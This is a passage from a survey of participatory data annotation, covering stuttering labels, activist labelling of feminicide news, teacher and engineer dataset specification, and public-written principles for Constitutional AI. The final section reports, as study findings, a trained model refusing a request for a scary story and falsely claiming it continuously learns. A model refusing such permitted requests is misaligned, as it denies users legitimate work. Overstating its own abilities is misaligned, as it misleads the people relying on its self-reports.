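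Bin and Wu discussed whether breathing techniques that people use to avoid a block should count as stuttering. Bin advised annotators not to pay much attention to breathing, but also said that sometimes "trying not to stutter, is actually part of stuttering". The guidelines still mention breathing as a useful cue, with a note that such cues are not strict rules. Asking all speakers to check the annotations of their own speech would recover some of what listeners miss, but it would take a lot of time, and hearing their own stutter can distress some people.

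It is too early to say whether the guidelines produce more consistent labels or better models. Tang and colleagues do not report kappa for annotators working with and without the guidelines, and they trained no model on the new labels. The study had only eight participants. All four who helped revise the guidelines had experience annotating stuttered speech and were active in stuttering organisations, and Sridhar had also produced the labels that prompted the study. People who stutter but have no interest in AI or advocacy might have wanted different guidelines.

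Testing the new labels will be complicated, because a model trained on one set of labels usually scores best when tested on the same set. A fairer test would measure something that directly matters to speakers, such as how often a voice assistant interrupts them.

Researchers continue to use Sep-28k. *Predicting Upcoming Stuttering Events from Three-Second Audio* (2026) describes a model trained on 20,131 of its clips, and *Multilingual Stutter Event Detection for English, German, and Mandarin Speech* (2026) combines it with three other datasets. Sridhar re-labelled less than a tenth of the collection, so most clips have only the original annotators' labels.

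## Activists and journalists labelling news about feminicide

Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women and girls, cisgender or transgender. Cruxên, in *The revolution shall not be automated*, describes it as violence that reflects wider inequalities. Many English speakers say "femicide", but Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, prefer "feminicide" because it draws attention to the state's role in letting the killings go unchecked. Feminist groups in Uruguay adopted the word in 2014 for the same reason, according to Derechos Digitales' *Latin America in a Glimpse 2024*.

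Official counts of feminicide are often incomplete. Cruxên reports that a research group counted at least 1,706 feminicides in Brazil in 2023, 16% more than the official figure. Many activists therefore keep their own records, mainly from news reports. They often object to these reports, many of which blame the victim, dwell on the injuries or treat each killing as an isolated crime.

*Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which 79 people from 35 countries, mainly activists, journalists and researchers, helped to label news reports about feminicide or to decide how to label them between December 2024 and October 2025. The labels marked harmful and constructive ways of reporting. Unlike people who stutter, who could compare a label with what they had felt while speaking, these participants had to judge questions such as whether a newspaper should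 print the street where a woman died. The answer depends on local law and custom and on how readers will interpret the detail, so the participants had good reasons to disagree.

### Earlier tools for finding news reports

The organisers belong to Data Against Feminicide, a project started in 2019 by Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT, Silvana Fumega of a Latin American open-data organisation, and Helena Suárez Val, who has monitored feminicide in Uruguay for more than ten years. The project worked with activists to design a browser extension that highlights names, places and ages in an article, and a service that emails activists relevant news reports.

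The email service searches thousands of news sources, and a model scores how likely each report is to be relevant. The service drops reports that score below a threshold, groups those that seem to describe the same killing, and sends the rest to the activists. For one group in the United States, about 15,000 reports a day matched the search, and the model let through fewer than 1%. This spared the group much distressing reading. The English and Spanish models were each trained on only about 400 labelled articles.

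Activists helped to choose those articles, but the tool still worked poorly for some groups. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) describes an eight-week trial with seven groups in 2021. Each week, the groups rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the tools had made their work easier or less taxing. The four groups that tracked all feminicides in a region gave an average of 3.86. The three that tracked killings of Black or Indigenous women gave averages between 2.55 and 2.83, because the service sometimes sent them nothing and sometimes sent large numbers of irrelevant reports.

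The training articles may have included too few such cases, and newspapers often leave out a victim's race or do not report the killing. Dogan concludes that participatory methods cannot fully prevent this kind of failure. That seems right, because activists' corrections to labels cannot make up for missing articles.

The project then built separate datasets and models with some of these groups. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes repeated rounds of collecting and labelling data, focusing on the models' weaknesses and reconsidering whom "feminicide" includes. To find women killed by police, for example, one model picked out reports of police violence, and a second, trained only on such reports, identified the feminicides among them. In early evaluations, the specialised models returned a much higher share of relevant reports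 than the general one.

So the team already had evidence that one model could serve some groups badly. But in *Feminicide & machine learning*, an early description of the project, the team had hoped that automation would help standardise definitions and taxonomies. The workshops on news coverage began with a similar hope.

### The workshops and the starting labels

| Stage | Date | People | Pay per person |
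|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese | December 2024 | 50 | None |
| Spanish workshop | May 2025 | About 30 | $60, or $100 for facilitators |
| English workshop | July 2025 | 14 | $60, or $100 for facilitators |
| Individual labelling | Until October 2025 | 28 | $40, plus $50 to $150 for five or more articles |

All the workshops were online. The first began with short talks on how people build AI systems and what annotators do. Participants then joined rooms of five to ten people who shared a language. Each person read and labelled one to three articles, and the group discussed the results. At the end, everybody honoured the victims and survivors and did a breathing exercise.

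The researchers had drafted a label scheme from published reporting guidelines and Suárez Val's earlier work. Gao and colleagues reproduce an English labelling screen that divides about 20 labels into good and bad practices. The good practices include sentences that make clear who did the killing, statistics that put it in context, and a helpline number. The bad ones include sensational language, blaming the victim, and "otherness", meaning details that present the people involved as a different kind of person. Annotators marked the relevant words in each article and rated its overall quality from 1 to 7.

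The researchers told participants that this scheme was a starting point, and changed it after the first workshop. Participants had pointed out that photographs could blame or sensationalise as much as the text, so the researchers added images to the task. They also added a category for passive sentences that excuse the perpetrator, which participants said were common in Spanish-language coverage.

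### Why the team gave up on one label scheme

At first, the researchers wanted one labelling scheme for everybody, because a model learns poorly from labels that mean different things in different batches. They wrote it in English, their common working language, and translated it into Spanish and Portuguese. One English example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase that people have long used to excuse or justify feminicide. Annotators who followed the Spanish example would look for excuses, which have a separate label in the scheme, instead of the lurid style that the English example illustrated.

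A more careful translation could have fixed that. The disagreement about crime locations was harder to resolve, because participants came from places with different rules for documenting crimes and there were good arguments on both sides. In a later discussion, one participant said that locations let activists map where killings happen, but that naming a poor neighbourhood leads readers to conclude that everyone there is violent. The English screen settles the question by giving the exact location of the crime as an example of irrelevant detail.

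Published guidelines also conflict over whether to name the victim. Some news organisations do so to honour the person's memory. South Korean media usually withhold the name to protect the family's privacy. For Apache people and some Aboriginal groups in Australia, naming the dead breaks a serious taboo.

Some of this conflict comes from asking annotators to describe an article and judge it at the same time. A neutral label such as "names the victim" could mean the same thing everywhere, and each country could decide separately whether naming is good practice. This would work for names and locations, but not for a label such as "otherness", because annotators need local knowledge to see that a detail marks somebody as an outsider.

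The researchers responded to the disagreements by holding separate workshops in Spanish and English, hoping that people who shared a language would also share more of the relevant background. They could instead have settled the disagreements themselves or taken a majority vote, though in a vote the Spanish speakers, who made up 60% of the people at the first workshop, could have outvoted everyone else.

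Gao and colleagues call the aim of these workshops tactical consensus, a working agreement on categories that a group negotiates so that a tool can be built for one specific context. Participants don't have to agree on what good journalism is in general, and another group can reach a different agreement. The project gets consistent labels within each group but gives up having a single labelling scheme for all groups.

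### Agreement in Spanish and in English

Most people at the Spanish workshop came from Latin America, and the organisers put them in rooms of three to five by country or region. The Mexican group read an article about a woman who had worked as an escort. One participant noticed that the article repeatedly lowered the woman's moral standing while raising the man's, calling him first a client and then a banker. The group argued that the scheme covered too little of how articles portray perpetrators. They suggested recording what an article reveals about a perpetrator's job and his relationship to the victim, and whether it uses a supposed link to drug trafficking to justify the crime.

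A Caribbean group discussed a Cuban news report that a man had killed a 17-year-old with a machete in a *batey*, a poor settlement. One participant had labelled the mention of the machete as sensationalism. Another, from Puerto Rico, where most recorded feminicides involve guns, said that reports of killings in poor communities mention the weapon to mark the people there as different. The first participant was persuaded and said that the definition of "othering" should cover such details. If they had labelled the article without discussing it, the data would have shown their disagreement but not the reason for it.

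The English workshop had 14 participants, from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most of them spoke English as a second language. The organisers could group them only by large regions, such as Asia or Europe. Much of the discussion was about differences between countries, including whether to use the term "feminicide", "honour killing" or "dowry death".

An Egyptian participant pointed out that English-language reports from the region are often written by younger journalists for Western readers, and are usually more progressive than reports in Arabic. A dataset of English-language articles would therefore give a misleading picture of Egyptian coverage. Using translated articles avoids this problem, and the one on the reproduced screen was translated from Croatian. But a translator may turn a passive sentence into an active one, and annotators have to label that difference.

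The English speakers could agree in smaller groups. In the European room, people read a trial report that described the killing in great detail. One participant found the detail excessive. Another agreed, but had used details from such reports, like the man following and threatening the woman, to piece together a pattern of control before the killing. The facilitator suggested that "sensationalism" described the quality of the information and that the scheme also needed a label for its quantity.

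Gao and colleagues were able to combine the Spanish-speaking groups' proposals into one working scheme, but found it much harder to combine those of the English-speaking groups. They conclude that language was a useful stand-in for shared context in Latin America, but a poor one among people who had only English in common.

This explanation is convincing, though the comparison is rough. The Spanish workshop was about twice as large, and its members had shown more interest in continuing the project. The organisers themselves also made the judgement that it worked better. They give no agreement scores for either group and don't compare how consistently the two groups labelled articles.

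The word "consensus" also needs some care, because participants negotiated the ideas among themselves but the researchers decided how those ideas entered the schemes. After the workshops, the researchers looked for recurring points in the transcripts and revised the schemes. They mention no vote on the result. Annotators could propose further changes in a group chat, at weekly meetings and on a shared board, and some did.

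Splitting the work also doubled the organising and slowed the labelling. Portuguese speakers had made up 8% of the first workshop, but when the paper appeared in April 2026 they had not yet had their own workshop, and the team was still discussing whether it had the capacity to hold one.

### How much shared commitments helped

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that participants' shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. The organisers had recruited through their existing network of activists and researchers and through journalists' organisations. In the conversations the paper reproduces, participants argue about how to recognise a harmful practice, but nobody defends blaming the victim or suggests that current coverage is fair.

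Whether this is a weakness depends on what the labels are for. Activists who want to hold newspapers to account can reasonably use a standard that activists wrote. A tool for newsrooms would also need editors to accept the standard. One of the good practices listed on the English screen is advocating social, political or legal change, which many editors would regard as comment rather than reporting. Those editors might soon reject a working agreement reached without them.

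The journalists who took part provided some check on this. In one room, participants asked the journalist in their group before making claims about normal newsroom practice. One participant said afterwards that journalists could explain when a sentence that looked objectionable was standard. But journalists who volunteer for a workshop on feminist AI are unlikely to be the ones whose reporting most needs to change.

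The project shows that people with similar aims can reach agreement across several countries. It is much weaker evidence about groups whose members disagree over the aim. In such groups, a scheme that everyone accepts may leave out whatever the less powerful members cared about. Gao and colleagues recognise this danger and say that the most marginalised people should be at the centre of such negotiations, but their project was not a hard test of whether that can work.

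### What participants decided and what they were paid

Besides influencing the categories, participants chose some of the data. One suggested that everyone contribute recent articles from their own region, and the organisers did this in the second round. During the individual labelling, annotators noticed that the collection contained few examples of responsible reporting and looked for more. A model needs examples of both responsible and irresponsible reporting, so the annotators met one of the project's instrumental needs without being told to. After a preparatory meeting, some participants also acted as participation brokers for a session, running a discussion room for higher pay.

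The organisers kept control of pay. They told the 28 annotators in advance that the work would be paid, but not how much, because the organisers had not yet decided. They considered asking the annotators what would be fair, but decided against it because budgets and the rules for international payments left little room for change, and they did not want to burden people with a consultation that could achieve little.

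That is a good reason not to ask annotators how large the budget should be, but it does not explain why they could not help decide how to divide it. The organisers were unsure how to divide it, because they wanted to recognise people who read slowly, helped others or found new articles, and not reward only volume. In the end, they paid everybody $40 and added between $50 and $150 for those who had labelled at least five articles.

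Each annotator labelled between one and 60 articles, with an average of 15.5. Under these rules, somebody who labelled four articles received $40, or $10 per article, and somebody who labelled five received at least $90, or $18 per article. Somebody who labelled 60 could receive at most $190, or about $3.17 per article. Flat payments protect people who can label only a few articles, but with this cut-off, labelling a fifth article raised the payment by at least $50. The annotators might have preferred another arrangement that cost the same.

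Paying people in many countries was difficult. The universities offered little guidance, some payments were late, and researchers had to advance money. The same sum was also worth much more in some countries than in others, and the organisers had not decided whether to adjust for this. Participants' comments on pay were mostly positive. Some compared the process with other projects they had joined, and expressed gratitude and even surprise. Gao and colleagues caution that unhappy participants may have kept quiet. They also thank participants by name in the paper, and report that participants wanted training, mentoring and public recognition as well as money.

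### The burden of reading, and whether more participation is better

Labelling these articles means reading closely about killings. The project's earlier email service was meant to reduce this kind of reading. Suárez Val told Derechos Digitales that several activists had stopped using Google Alerts because the number of cases was overwhelming. Paying annotators more for labelling more articles rewards them for reading more of this material, although the organisers encouraged them to take breaks.

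Annotators used the group chat and weekly video meetings to ask questions and to talk about their own work and personal troubles. One participant called the weekly conversations "profoundly enriching". During the first workshop, people in one Spanish-speaking room became so angry at sensational headlines that they began labelling before the exercise formally started. Working together seems to have helped many annotators, but the evidence comes from people who stayed or chose to give feedback, and Gao and colleagues did not measure distress.

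Gao and colleagues use this burden to argue that more participation is not always better. Of the 44 or so people in the second round of workshops, 28 went on to label articles individually. The other 16 or so did not necessarily lose anything, since they may have wanted to discuss the categories without spending their free time reading about murders. They therefore recommend offering several levels of involvement and letting people choose their own and change it later.

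This is a fair objection to any scale that scores a project higher just for involving people in more stages. It is a weaker objection to giving people more decision power, because a participant can have a veto over one category without labelling any articles. Someone can also label 60 articles and have no say in decisions. A project can limit the burden by reducing the number of tasks and still leave the important decisions to participants.

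Letting people choose how much to take part also affects whose judgement the data reflect. Those who continued could revise the scheme each week, and they supplied all the labels from the individual stage. If people who had lost a relative to feminicide were more likely to stop, for instance, the dataset would contain less of what they knew. The project could reduce this risk by asking those who had left to review the final categories, which would take perhaps an hour and involve no new articles.

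### Whether to build an AI tool at all

Before the first workshop, the organisers already planned to use the labelled articles to design and build an AI-based tool to support journalists, according to Datos Contra Feminicidio's invitation to the event, *Los medios contra el feminicidio* (2024). That year, Suárez Val told Derechos Digitales that the team was exploring large language models. The tool it was designing would point out possible bias in news coverage and recommend improvements.

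Gao and colleagues say they also wanted to find out where AI would not help. A team can plan a tool and still be willing to abandon it. But the invitation probably attracted people who were at least curious about AI. Everybody who answered the feedback survey gave learning about feminist AI as a main reason for joining.

Even so, participants had serious doubts about using AI. In the second round of workshops, they suggested tools for the people who write and read the news, with or without AI. They then imagined a journalist using AI to revise an article and wrote down their fears, concerns, hopes and strategies. They worried that stories would all sound alike, that the writing would lose its humanity, and that a model would introduce false information. One participant hoped that producing the data and a prototype would teach people to read the news critically, so that "the AI system itself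 may ultimately be unnecessary".

The organisers took this seriously, and came to regard learning and the exchange of knowledge as goals whether or not a tool followed. Participants could therefore argue against building a tool, whereas none of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed had let participants rule one out. However, Gao and colleagues describe no point at which participants could settle the question, so the final decision appears to remain with the organisers. They report no finished tool, but they were still testing technical approaches on the dataset when they published the paper.

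It helped that the researchers had not promised anyone a product. A research centre at Brown University supported their work, and they could publish what they had learned from the workshops alone. A company that had promised a client a model would have found it much harder to treat the model as optional.

The dataset may also be too small for some kinds of tool. Twenty-eight people labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, producing about 434 sets of labels, which may include several for the same article. The earlier email service needed roughly that many articles in each language to learn only to distinguish relevant from irrelevant reports. The new scheme has about 20 labels, and the articles are divided between two languages, so some labels probably have very few examples. The data may be more useful for testing a language model that follows written definitions than for training a new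 model.

Disagreements between annotators are also useful without a model. Gao and colleagues suggest that future annotation software could record annotators' reasons and confidence, so that a dataset would preserve disagreements instead of reducing them to one answer. As the labelling was ending, two participants asked to study the disagreements in this dataset and to organise a session where annotators could discuss them.

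## Teachers and students specifying datasets with engineers

In every project described so far, somebody had made decisions about the data before the participants joined. An obvious remedy is to invite people earlier, while the dataset is still being planned. Tan, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Is a Seat at the Table Enough?* by asking teachers, students and engineers to write dataset specifications together for school software.

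In *A Data-Centered Approach to Education AI* (2024), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Hariharan Subramonyam, one of the researchers, compares documenting a dataset's flaws after the model exists to putting a warning label on a cigarette packet. He wanted to prevent the flaws instead.

The sessions were exercises, and nobody had to build what the groups agreed on. They are good evidence of what teachers and students ask for and how engineers respond, but they cannot show whether the agreements would have been kept to in a real project.

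### Ten groups and a five-part document

The researchers held ten two-hour sessions over Zoom with 40 people and paid them $50 each. Every group had a machine learning engineer and a teacher. Nine had a student, eight had a designer, and three had a legal or ethics specialist, whom the researchers struggled to recruit. Most of the software was for schools, but the researchers recruited undergraduates rather than younger students for convenience and because of research ethics rules.

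Three groups specified data for a system that judges from images whether students are engaged, three for a system that predicts which students will drop out, and three for a system that grades essays. The remaining group worked on career recommendations based on CVs. The researchers then abandoned this topic because schoolteachers knew little about it.

Each group saw a mock-up of its system with sample inputs and outputs, and then worked through a document in five parts.

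| Part | What the group had to specify |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who will use the system, whom it will affect, and in what setting |
| Composition | What to record about each example, which labels to use, and which groups of people the data must represent |
| Collection | Where the data come from, how people consent, who labels the data and what they earn |
| Evaluation | How to recognise good data, and what to do about errors, gaps and sensitive details |
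| Continued use | Who may have access to the data later, and for what purposes |

The researchers adapted the questions from Datasheets for Datasets, a template for documenting datasets, keeping those that people could answer in advance. They left the size of the dataset for later. A research coordinator led each discussion and typed the points of agreement into the document on a shared screen, so the specification reflected the coordinator's understanding of what the group had agreed.

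### How a pass grade became a column

In one of the drop-out groups, a teacher wanted the data to include results from ordinary classes as well as standardised exam scores. The teacher suggested recording whether a student had passed a class with a C or higher, and asked if this would be much harder to add. The engineer did not think so: "You add a column, and the value is yes or no."

The teacher prevailed, probably because the request was already in a form a model could use. Teachers and students in the study also wanted data on homelessness, trauma at home and how students got on with their teachers. These factors may explain much more about why somebody leaves school, but school records often omit them, and participants doubted whether collecting data on some of them would be feasible or ethical.

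The engineer's answer dealt only with how to encode the grade. In the published exchange, neither of them asks whether a C means the same thing in two schools. A student in an essay-grading group said that teachers have different ideas of what an A or a B is, and an engineer in another group proposed standardising the marks of strict and lenient schools. A grade awarded in June also comes too late to help predict who will leave in March. Tan and colleagues found that participants sometimes asked for training data that a school might be unable to keep collecting once the system was in use.

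The availability of data was also uncertain. Several teachers did not know who controlled student records and wanted an administrator present. An engineer in another drop-out group assumed that the university would have everything. Tan and colleagues attribute this assumption to engineers' training, in which they usually receive ready-made datasets.

### Changing a label and changing what it measures

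A teacher in a second drop-out group objected to the labels "dropped out" and "did not drop out". The teacher feared that administrators would treat a prediction as a reason to push a student out of school, and proposed predicting whether students were "on track to graduate". Tan and colleagues report that in many cases groups adopted the labels teachers recommended.

An engineer can accept this particular change at almost no cost. If "on track" just means "not going to drop out", then:

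chance of being on track = 1 − chance of dropping out

The 50 students with the highest risk of dropping out are therefore the 50 with the lowest chance of being on track. The new wording may well affect how staff treat those students, but an administrator who wants to get rid of them still has the same list. Some participants went further and wanted labels for the kind of support a student needed. Those labels would change what the model learns, but to create them, somebody would have to find out what support had helped earlier students.

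Teachers met more resistance when they objected to using a label at all. In one of the engagement groups, a teacher and an engineer had a long, heated argument about labelling students as frustrated or confused. The teacher said that many white teachers read the behaviour of Black and white students differently, and that judging a student's mood was a teacher's job. Tan and colleagues report that teachers in disputes like this persisted until the group understood their concern. They do not say whether this group dropped the labels, so the engineer may have understood the objection without accepting it.

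A designer who had taught special education suggested that students label their own engagement, so that the project could measure how far their labels differed from their teachers' impressions. This would preserve a disagreement that a majority vote would hide. But a student in the same group pointed out that someone who seems to be watching the screen in an online class may be looking at a phone. If appearances are that misleading, the project needs a different kind of data or should not build the system. The exercise was already limited to images, and none of its five parts covered whether the system should exist.

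### What the students added

Students were often good at predicting problems with the data. One warned that paying people for their CVs would tempt them to game the system, and thought survey questions would make them take it more seriously. Another said that grades alone would mislead, because failing advanced classes and doing very well in ordinary ones "says different stories".

The undergraduates were less reliable at defending other students. Several wanted to collect mental health information. One suggested asking someone in each class whether a particular classmate seemed likely to fail, and the engineer had to point out that bullies could use this. Tan and colleagues say the student had lost empathy with the people in the data. It may matter more that the undergraduates were not the schoolchildren the system would be used to assess, and that some felt uncomfortable as the youngest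 in a group of professionals and wanted to contribute something. The designers often said little, partly because the researchers running the sessions had taken over much of a designer's usual work.

### Technical words and engineers' authority

Engineers did most of the explaining, and some of their explanations gave teachers and students more choice. Participants were reluctant to record race, age or gender because they assumed that the model would use these to make predictions. One engineer explained that a team can also use them to check whether the data are biased. People who know this can ask for a bias check without agreeing to let the model use these details in its predictions.

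Another engineer compared training a model on one school with training it on a whole district. A single school might have too few records, but a poor school's drop-out patterns might differ from those of its richer neighbours. The teacher then talked about accuracy and generalisation, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that the explanation had empowered the teacher to help decide. The reply is hard to follow, because the teacher leaned towards the district for its larger amount of data while also saying that a more general model would be less accurate. It shows that the teacher had picked up the vocabulary, but is weaker evidence that the choice was clear to them.

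Other teachers went quiet. One felt unqualified because the system was for older students than they had taught. When groups ran short of knowledge or energy, they tended to let the engineer lead them through the decisions.

The engineers did not always want that authority, or have it in their normal work. One wanted an ethics panel to decide which groups to represent. Another, choosing between label schemes, said engineers usually have no such choice: "I don't design how people give their data." So persuading the engineer in a workshop may achieve little if an absent manager or client normally specifies the dataset.

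### The support that the researchers recommend

The brokers' tutorials described earlier taught participants about machine learning. Tan and colleagues want engineers to study too, by reading about the schools and the politics around them before a session. They also recommend giving everyone a defined role and some time to think alone. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a school project in which teachers and language-technology researchers spent several months on workshops, prototypes and shared lessons. The project helped the teachers' subject only because the teachers came to understand the data practices and the researchers came to understand the subject, and two hours is not enough time for that.

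The groups had the most trouble with evaluation. One teacher wanted to judge an essay grader by whether students learned from its feedback, but admitted this was "really hard". The engineers could not translate it into a requirement for the data. A trial in real classes could measure learning, but it would need a finished tool, so the group could not use it to decide which essays to collect first. Tan and colleagues recommend developing measures of quality that teachers and engineers both understand, though they do not propose one.

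Participants in every session wanted to be involved at each later stage, because they feared that harmful assumptions would return once they had left. Some suggested writing standards together and periodically checking the data against them. Tan and colleagues agree, and also suggest that companies hire teachers. They describe their own workshops as consultation, and acknowledge that such events become performative if nobody is accountable for carrying out the recommendations. They would also prefer communities to choose their own representatives, which they had not arranged for these workshops.

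### Whether starting earlier removes the limits

Teachers were involved early enough to make decisions that participants in labelling projects rarely get to make. They could add a feature or rename a category before anybody had collected data, when the change meant editing a document instead of rechecking thousands of pictures.

The need for enough examples came up sooner when teachers helped specify the engagement data. They wanted it to cover different types of school, places, ages, subjects, ways of working and learning needs. Distinguishing two types of school, three kinds of location, four age bands, three subjects, students working alone or together, and students with or without a special education plan would give 288 combinations (2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2), and 50 images of each would come to 14,400. A model can learn without examples of every combination, but nobody can check how well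 it works for the missing ones, and examples of some combinations would be very hard to find.

The groups saw this problem and considered restricting a system to one age group or type of school. A restriction in the specification is visible, whereas engineers can drop a small category later without anyone noticing. The restriction also protects excluded students from a model that was never tested on people like them, although those students lose whatever benefit the system offers.

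Participants accepted the need for consistent labels too. They planned to hire several qualified, diverse labellers and calculate agreement scores. They also found that relying on consent could unbalance the dataset, because students who volunteer their essays may send only their best ones.

Cost was the limit the workshops tested least. Participants complained that they had no budget, staffing or timetable to work within, which made it hard to choose. The study therefore cannot show how many of their requests a project would have paid for, and Tan and colleagues make no claim about affordability.

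People also discover some limits only when they work with real data. ORBIT's researchers learned how many videos they needed by training models on them. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023) describes a project in which teachers labelled and answered students' maths mistakes. While labelling, the teachers found that a single reply was not enough to carry out the strategy they had chosen, so the format was changed to let them simulate the student's response in the labelling software and continue.

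### From a workshop to a classroom

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to follow a specification written jointly by teachers, students and engineers through to a working classroom system. Recent projects involve teachers in other ways. Educators helped design *ClassMind* (2025), which gives teachers feedback on recordings of their lessons, and teachers then tested it. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes designing classroom AI with secondary teachers. Sixteen maths teachers and two professors tried out *EduCoder* (2025), software for labelling classroom conversations. Mei Tan, who led the 2023 study, later helped run an event on how teachers evaluate AI tools, described in *Practitioner Voices Summit* (Demszky, Mah and Higgins, 2026).

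The closest case is the Community Builder, or CoBi, which listens to small groups of middle-school students and shows the class examples of good collaboration. To protect privacy, it combines the results from all the groups before displaying them. *The Community Builder (CoBi)* (Breideband, Bush and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to workshops where young people said they wanted help building strong communities in class. *Co-designing AI with Youth Partners* (Chang, Tissenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which 30 young people from historically marginalised groups imagined what AI could do in schools.

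Young people influenced CoBi's purpose, but the designers took its four categories from a science curriculum: respect, equity, community and moving the group's thinking forward. *Computational Modeling of Collaborative Discourse to Enable Feedback and Reflection*, by Chandler, Breideband and colleagues, reports that researchers then matched three of these to items in an existing scheme for coding teamwork, leaving equity for a later version, and that four coders labelled the recordings.

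Each class writes its own examples of the categories, such as "Don't talk over others", but CoBi uses these only to help select which remarks to display, not to retrain the model, which scores short stretches of speech. One class's rule, "Contribute equally", describes a whole conversation, so no one can tell from a single remark whether students followed it.

Chandler and colleagues asked 33 adults on a survey platform to rate the selected remarks from 1 to 5. Remarks chosen for their similarity to students' own rules averaged 2.16, while those chosen by a simple method that favoured longer remarks averaged 2.38. But the adults judged the remarks against general definitions of the three categories, so the test could not show whether the students would have recognised their own rules in them.

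Classroom noise caused a problem that no workshop could have fixed. The speech recogniser's average word error rate on students' speech was 68.9%. Using automatic transcripts, the best versions of the models found only 15% to 22% of the remarks that the coders had marked, and 38% to 46% of the remarks the models picked out were correct. The 23 students in an early trial attributed their results to their own behaviour and did not consider that CoBi might be wrong, and students who trust the system that much are unlikely to challenge its labels.

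iSAT, the research institute that developed CoBi, reports testing it in classrooms in close coordination with teachers before the institute's first phase ended in 2025. The University of Colorado Boulder, where iSAT is based, describes a second version for use with three curriculum units and says researchers are still studying whether CoBi affects learning.

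## Members of the public writing principles for a language model

The teachers and students in those workshops at least knew what kind of school software they were planning, but a chatbot built on a large language model has no single purpose. The same model may explain a tax form, play a villain in a story and answer somebody who is thinking of suicide, so nearly everyone is a stakeholder. Two companies have each asked about 1,000 members of the public how such a model should behave. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did so in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its results in August 2025.

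### How a written principle labels data

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model makes some of the comparisons between answers that chatbot developers usually pay people to make. The chatbot receives a message and writes two answers. A model then picks one of them based on a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". The full list of principles is called the constitution. The project stores each choice as a label, and training on many of these labels makes the chatbot give the preferred kind of answer more often.

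Whoever writes the constitution therefore writes the annotation guidelines. The model does the labelling instead of the workers in Sofia, and it follows the constitution's principles instead of the client's PDF. Revising the guidelines is also much easier, because the model can relabel everything under a new principle without anybody rechecking thousands of items by hand.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), an article on law and AI, argues that a constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. This is true of the constitution's text, but readers still have to guess how a model will apply its principles.

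### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write a constitution for a language model. They recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race because of how the company tracked demographics. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more junk answers. This excluded people who knew nothing about chatbots, although a chatbot might still affect them.

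Participants used an adapted version of Polis, an online tool for voting on other people's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. Pilot participants who saw no examples had often proposed things outside the project's scope, so the researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution.

The public submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275. Most of the criteria for removal were ordinary, such as duplication, nonsense and abuse. But the researchers also removed requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as for the AI to report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. Many chatbots can now send messages and operate other software, so that request would deserve consideration today.

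The researchers used a score called group-aware consensus to choose among the 275. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other.

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 79% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50). The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, which requires about 85% support in both groups, or at least 72.3% in one if everyone in the other agrees.

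*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still "a kind of rule by the majority". The score is much stricter than a simple majority and gives each of the two groups nearly a veto, but it does not protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups. If a tenth of each group objects to a statement and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the statement passes. Huang and colleagues did not break the votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy, so their analysis does not show whether this happened to disabled participants, for example.

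The researchers chose the cut-off to suit training. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They had not changed their training procedure and thought it was more likely to work on a list of similar length. A similar length would also make the two models easier to compare. These are sensible reasons for a first experiment, but the researchers did not test whether a longer list would have caused problems.

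Few people would oppose most of the statements that passed, such as that the AI should be kind. The statements that it should put the common good before individual preferences and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare both failed. Huang and colleagues see the high level of agreement as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. That seems too hopeful, because the selection rule removed the questions that divided people. People who agree on a principle may also disagree about how to apply it, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. People on Polis could not discuss anything with each other, unlike the activists who labelled news about feminicide, who reached a tactical consensus by arguing over real articles.

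### What happened to the wording

Three of the public's statements concerned disability. One asked for AI to be "adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities", another for it to be accessible to them, and a third for it to be understanding of them. Three researchers independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by consensus. They combined the disability statements into one sentence and reworded it as an instruction to prefer the response that is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with ...". This became principle 14 of the 75 in the public constitution.

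The principle kept nearly all its original wording, but it can do less than the people who wrote it may have wanted. Someone who asks for accessible AI may be thinking of an app that works with a screen reader, or a voice assistant that waits during a stuttering block. Choosing between two written answers can teach a model to explain things more considerately, but it cannot add these features to a product.

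The format also turned prohibitions into comparisons. The public's statement "AI should never control humans" became part of a principle under which the model chooses the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". The model still has to choose one if both responses are manipulative. Several people wanted the AI to identify itself as an AI, one of them "immediately", but under the final principle the model chooses the response that does this most.

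Some principles had effects that the public may not have foreseen. One favours the response that is "least scary", and when the researchers asked the resulting model for a very scary story about death, it refused. Another favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously learning, while the comparison model said that conversations did not change what it knew. The public probably wanted a system that improves, but training on pairs of answers can reward a model for saying that it improves.

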